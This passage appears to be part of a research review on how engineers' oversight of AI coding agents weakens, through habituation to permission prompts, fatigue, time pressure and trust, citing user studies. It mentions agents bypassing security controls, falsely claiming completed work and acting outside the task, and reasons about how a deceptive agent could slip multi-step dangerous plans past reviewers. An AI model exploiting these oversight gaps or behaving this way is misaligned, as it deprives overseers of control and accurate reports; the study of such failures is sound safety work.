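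Convenience is an obvious reason to turn off permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Someone who does this makes one decision that covers thousands of later actions, and her attention to the prompts can't fade afterward because she no longer sees them.

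### Failures people have lived through

Records of approvals and interruptions don't measure how serious people think an agent's failures are. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of 23 kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control or claiming to have done work that it hadn't. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. This produced 365 sets of ratings.

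People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than did people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice and were more willing to keep giving work to agents. Mittal and colleagues adjusted for the kind of failure and for differences between raters, so the result isn't merely due to minor failures being more common than serious ones.

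This study is the closest evidence on AI engineers to the familiarity claim, because it connects contact with a hazard to a judgement of how bad the hazard is. Just under half of the participants worked in software engineering, and about a third in research. Mittal and colleagues compare its result to the gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience. But the participants had experienced the failure itself, not a run of harmless outcomes, so if experience reassured them, it was probably because the failure turned out to be bearable.

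The experienced engineers may have met milder cases. "Acting outside the task" covers both an unwanted extra file and a wiped database, and far more people have met the extra file. Someone who has never had an agent do this may picture the wiped database. If each person rates the case they have in mind, the experienced one will give the lower rating, even though neither has misjudged anything. The scenarios reduced this problem by giving everyone a concrete case to read, but the question also covered that kind of failure in general.

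Selection could produce the same result. All 73 participants used agents often, and anyone who had lost a month's work to an agent might have stopped using them and so never taken part. The finding on noticeability has a separate problem, because people can only report failures they noticed. An engineer who didn't notice an agent weakening a security setting would be counted as never having experienced that failure.

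Some of the reassurance was probably accurate. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, listed the changes, discarded them all and redid the small fix by hand. They called the failure slightly serious, and now check every change before saving it. They rated the danger lower but also added a precaution, which doesn't suggest complacency.

Participants were also poor at recalling failures without help. Before they read any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure that met the study's definition. When prompted, at least one person reported having experienced every one of the 23 kinds of failure. If engineers judge an agent by what comes to mind, they will overlook many of the failures they have experienced.

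### Habituation, fatigue, time pressure and earned trust

An engineer might approve a command without reading it for several reasons, and each implies a different remedy.

| Reason | What should make her read carefully again |
|---|---|
| Habituation: repetition has weakened her response to prompts | A prompt that looks different |
| Fatigue: she is tired of making decisions | A rest |
| Time pressure: she has a deadline | A later deadline |
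| Earned trust: she believes the agent is reliable | Seeing it fail |

The reasons overlap, since a rest also partly restores a habituated response, and engineers facing a deadline will naturally leave alone an agent they trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found all four reasons when they interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time.

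One interviewee described what sounds like habituation, having worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, 63.6% said that they looked more closely at unexpected requests, and 76.6% at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra powers over the computer. Habituation to familiar requests could explain the first result, but both kinds of request are more likely to be dangerous, so a person who had not habituated should also look at them more closely. To distinguish habituation from sensible caution, researchers would have to vary the appearance of routine prompts, as others have done with security warnings.

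Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers as well as habituation could. Giving the testers a half-hour break and then another dangerous command might have shown which was responsible. One of Salerno's interviewees, who did read and decide on each request, called the work exhausting. In Wu's survey, most developers said agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

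Tiredness from answering prompts doesn't explain everything, though. A second group in Yan's experiment chose standing rules for four kinds of action before the simulated day began, and mostly chose to be asked each time. They answered about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that decided on everything. But they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, while the other group approved 40%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they saw only the kinds of action they had asked to see, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment. Still, fewer prompts did not make these people more careful, perhaps because having chosen the rules made them feel that the matter was already under control.

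Time pressure is clear in the interviews. One practitioner said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test whether the result ran, and ship it. Time pressure explains lapses on days when engineers are rushed, but it explains a steady rise in approval with experience only if experienced engineers are also more rushed. The reviewers on GitHub may have been, given how long pull requests waited for them.

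Earned trust has more support in the long-term records. About 32% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users fits this, especially since those users still stepped in. But trust can't fully explain the testers' results. It could explain why a tester would skip reading a prompt, but not why one would approve a clearly dangerous command after reading it. Fifty harmless prompts also wouldn't justify much trust, since the rate of dangerous commands could still be as high as about 6%.

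Whether trust in an agent is deserved depends on whether people see its failures. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 people who used an agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks did not catch.

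Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. They submitted the other 43 unfixed, and for 34 of those they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks, but much of it could not have revealed the fault, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced output that exposed the fault but did not see what it meant.

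Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, so much of the problem was a lack of skill, which more alertness would not have fixed. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If familiarity with agents had made people check less carefully, frequent users should have missed more faults, though 36 participants may be too few to detect a modest effect.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more vigilant for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that vigilance may fade after a single success, but they are cautious because the 11 cases came from only six people. Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round. If their extra vigilance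 had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%.

Feedback on silent faults may work better. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but when they did, they recognised the fault more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

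People's accounts of their own attention deserve similar caution. In Salerno's survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. The respondents were different people from Anthropic's testers and were working on real projects, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But people who have stopped reading prompts may not know it, so researchers who want to measure habituation will have to plant commands in real work, at random times, more than once per person.

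### From a missed command to a catastrophe

A missed command usually does limited harm. For example, an agent might delete some files, which the engineer then restores from a backup or spends the afternoon rewriting. Several of Salerno's interviewees confine their agents to a sealed-off part of the computer where mistakes can do little damage, so they give prompts less attention, which can be sensible.

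Engineers may carry the same habits into settings where mistakes can't be undone. For a missed command to contribute to a catastrophe, an agent would have to attempt something capable of great harm, a person would have to have the chance to stop it and fail to, and every other safeguard would have to fail too. The studies here measure only whether the person fails, mostly when little is at stake, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents will attempt such actions.

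It is unclear how the testers' 13.6% would translate into protection against a dangerous agent, because poor review of each command could still be a fairly good defence against a long plan. Suppose that an agent needed 20 separate dangerous commands to do something terrible, and that an engineer had a 13.6% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. At the later rate of 5%, she would have a 64% chance.

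But if 13.6% of engineers notice every dangerous command and the rest notice none, the chance of catching the plan is 13.6% no matter how many steps it has. The true figure probably lies between these cases, but nobody has measured it because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An agent trying to deceive its supervisor would also avoid commands that looked dangerous. The silent faults in Dissanayake's experiment may be a better guide to that situation, although the researchers planted them and no agent was trying to hide them.

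The link between missed commands and lowered perceived risk is also an inference. Anthropic's testers did not say how dangerous they thought agents were, and the reviewers on GitHub left only their verdicts and comments. To test this link, researchers would need to ask the same engineers every few months how dangerous they think agents are, and record how many planted commands they catch.
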